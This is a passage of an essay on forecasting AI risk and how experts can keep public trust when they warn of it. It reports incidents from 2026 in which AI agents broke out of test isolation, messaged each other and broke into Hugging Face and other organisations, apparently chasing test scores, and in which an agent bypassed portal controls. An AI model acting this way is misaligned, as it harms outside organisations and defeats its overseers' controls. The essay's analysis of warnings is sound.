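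People can score the smaller of these forecasts, though perhaps nobody will be able to score the largest. Using the smaller ones to judge the largest assumes that the two are linked. A forecaster might predict fraud and accidents very well but misjudge a danger that only far more capable systems would pose. A moderate disaster could also make a larger one less likely by frightening governments into acting, so many small losses don't always mean that a huge one is coming.

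### What the 2026 incidents confirm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

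Further cases came to light in September. The Hacker News (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files*, reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed controls on a website for Australian health statistics and reached non-public files, though no patient records were found. Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, describes a reported breach in Spain in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a weakness and gained access to personal data. The Spanish case belongs with the others only if nobody instructed the agent to break in.

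People also use AI tools to attack on purpose, which is a different danger from AI agents exceeding their instructions. On November 13, the FBI warned that criminals were using ARTEX, a program that automates several stages of a cyberattack. Eleven days later, news emerged of a breach of an unclassified system used by the CIA. Reports have linked ARTEX to the breach, but the attackers and their exact method remain unclear, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026). It is too early to count the FBI's warning as a hit, because the link is unconfirmed and the break-in may have happened before the warning. Even a confirmed link would not show whether AI agents exceed their instructions.

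The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three break-ins confirm one kind of warning. AI risk experts had long said that capable systems might pursue a goal in ways their designers did not want, and that the barriers around them might fail. Both things happened to real organisations. So Jones was too sweeping when he wrote in October that none of the alarms, including those about loss of control, had come true. He would be right if "loss of control" meant a permanent loss, because the companies contained their agents afterwards.

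The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) attributes the incidents mainly to flaws in oversight and engineering, which known security practices could reduce. Those flaws explain how the agents got out better than why they tried. A stronger barrier would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face without changing the agents' tendency to put a test score ahead of their designers' wishes. That tendency may do limited harm if companies can keep building barriers strong enough for more capable agents, but it matters a great deal if they can't. We can't tell which is the case from incidents involving weak barriers.

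How much the incidents should raise a listener's estimate of the risk of extinction depends on how strongly each side had expected them. Suppose she gives the extinction forecasters a 10% chance of being right. If they had put the probability of such incidents at 80% and the sceptics had put it at 40%, she should raise that chance to 18%. If the sceptics had also said 80%, because they expected careless engineering, she should leave it at 10%. These figures are invented. Few people on either side wrote down a probability in advance, so both sides can now say that events went as they expected.

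The incidents are also near misses, since they might have done much more harm. The public's reaction may depend on whether people see a break-in that did little damage as a sign of safety or as a disaster that almost happened, but the evidence for this comes from hypothetical choices about hurricanes.

### Which practices have evidence behind them

Researchers have tested some ways a warner might keep people's trust, mostly for hazards other than AI. In the table, "analogy alone" means that no study described here tested the practice, so the case for it rests on comparisons with past episodes.

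| Practice | Main support | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State a probability | Better compliance with road-salting advice and less blame after a non-event | Experiments |
| State a date | Browning's forecast could be judged on a named day | Analogy alone |
| Name what would count against the claim | Swine flu advisers never agreed on what evidence should change the plan | Analogy alone |
| Make the warning conditional | The staged release of GPT-2 | Analogy alone for its effect on trust |
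| Ask for cheap precautions first | The cost-loss rule, and weaker responses to smog alerts on consecutive days | Theory and indirect field evidence |
| Explain a non-event | Drivers forgave alarms that had a visible cause | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Keep scored records | Many forecasts reveal skill sooner than one | Mathematics, but analogy alone for its effect on trust |
| Ask experts regularly | Experts can't easily be blamed for answering a question | Analogy alone |
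| Let experts warn anonymously | People were more willing to warn | Experiments with imagined warnings |

The evidence best supports stating a probability, but the numbers in the experiments came from a known process, whereas AI risk experts rely on judgment. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, called 10% "not unreasonable" and said that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. A range would express this uncertainty better than a single figure. Experts should also say what action the number justifies, because a low probability can make a worthwhile precaution seem pointless, as LeClerc suspected in her salting experiments.

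Putting a date on a warning helps listeners more than it helps the expert, who risks a public failure like Browning's. The expert can reduce that risk by giving a probability for each of several dates, such as 2% by 2028 and 10% by 2036. If nothing has happened by 2028, listeners can then see that the expert expected this.

Naming what would count against a claim is especially useful when the final event can't be scored. For example, Kokotajlo could state how much faster AI development would have to be by the end of 2027 for his forecast to be right, and who should measure it. The conflicting reports on Anthropic and OpenAI show why he would need to choose the measure beforehand.

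The release of GPT-2 shows how hard it is to make a conditional warning precise. In August 2019, OpenAI (2019) planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of a smaller version could change the plan. One partner then showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI released the full model anyway. The decision may have been sensible, but OpenAI had never said which findings would be bad enough to stop the release, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the condition had been met.

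As the cost-loss rule predicts, people who disagree about the danger can agree on cheap precautions. The Korea Times dismisses panic about extinction, yet it supports outside audits, continuous monitoring of AI systems and confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities to the government. But cheap precautions may not be enough. If AI systems improved as quickly as Kokotajlo expects, a government that began with audits and waited for results might not have time for stronger measures.

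When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, an expert's explanation should work best if listeners can check it. If she says a new safeguard prevented the disaster, she could show what the same model does without that safeguard in a sealed test environment. If her forecast was wrong, she would do better to admit it and say what she has changed, although the value of such admissions for AI warnings is untested.

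Scored records would help settle parts of the dispute that now rest on selected examples, including Ball's claim that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong. The records would have to include reassuring predictions as well as alarming ones. Someone who said in 2025 that AI agents would never break into a real company without instructions should lose credit, and so should someone who forecast a catastrophe for 2026.

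Regular surveys avoid the problem of the most alarmed experts speaking first. Respondents may still be more or less worried than those who decline, so surveyors need to report how many declined. Anonymous warnings lack some of the weight of Coxon's resignation, because he put his name and money behind it and an anonymous expert can't do either.
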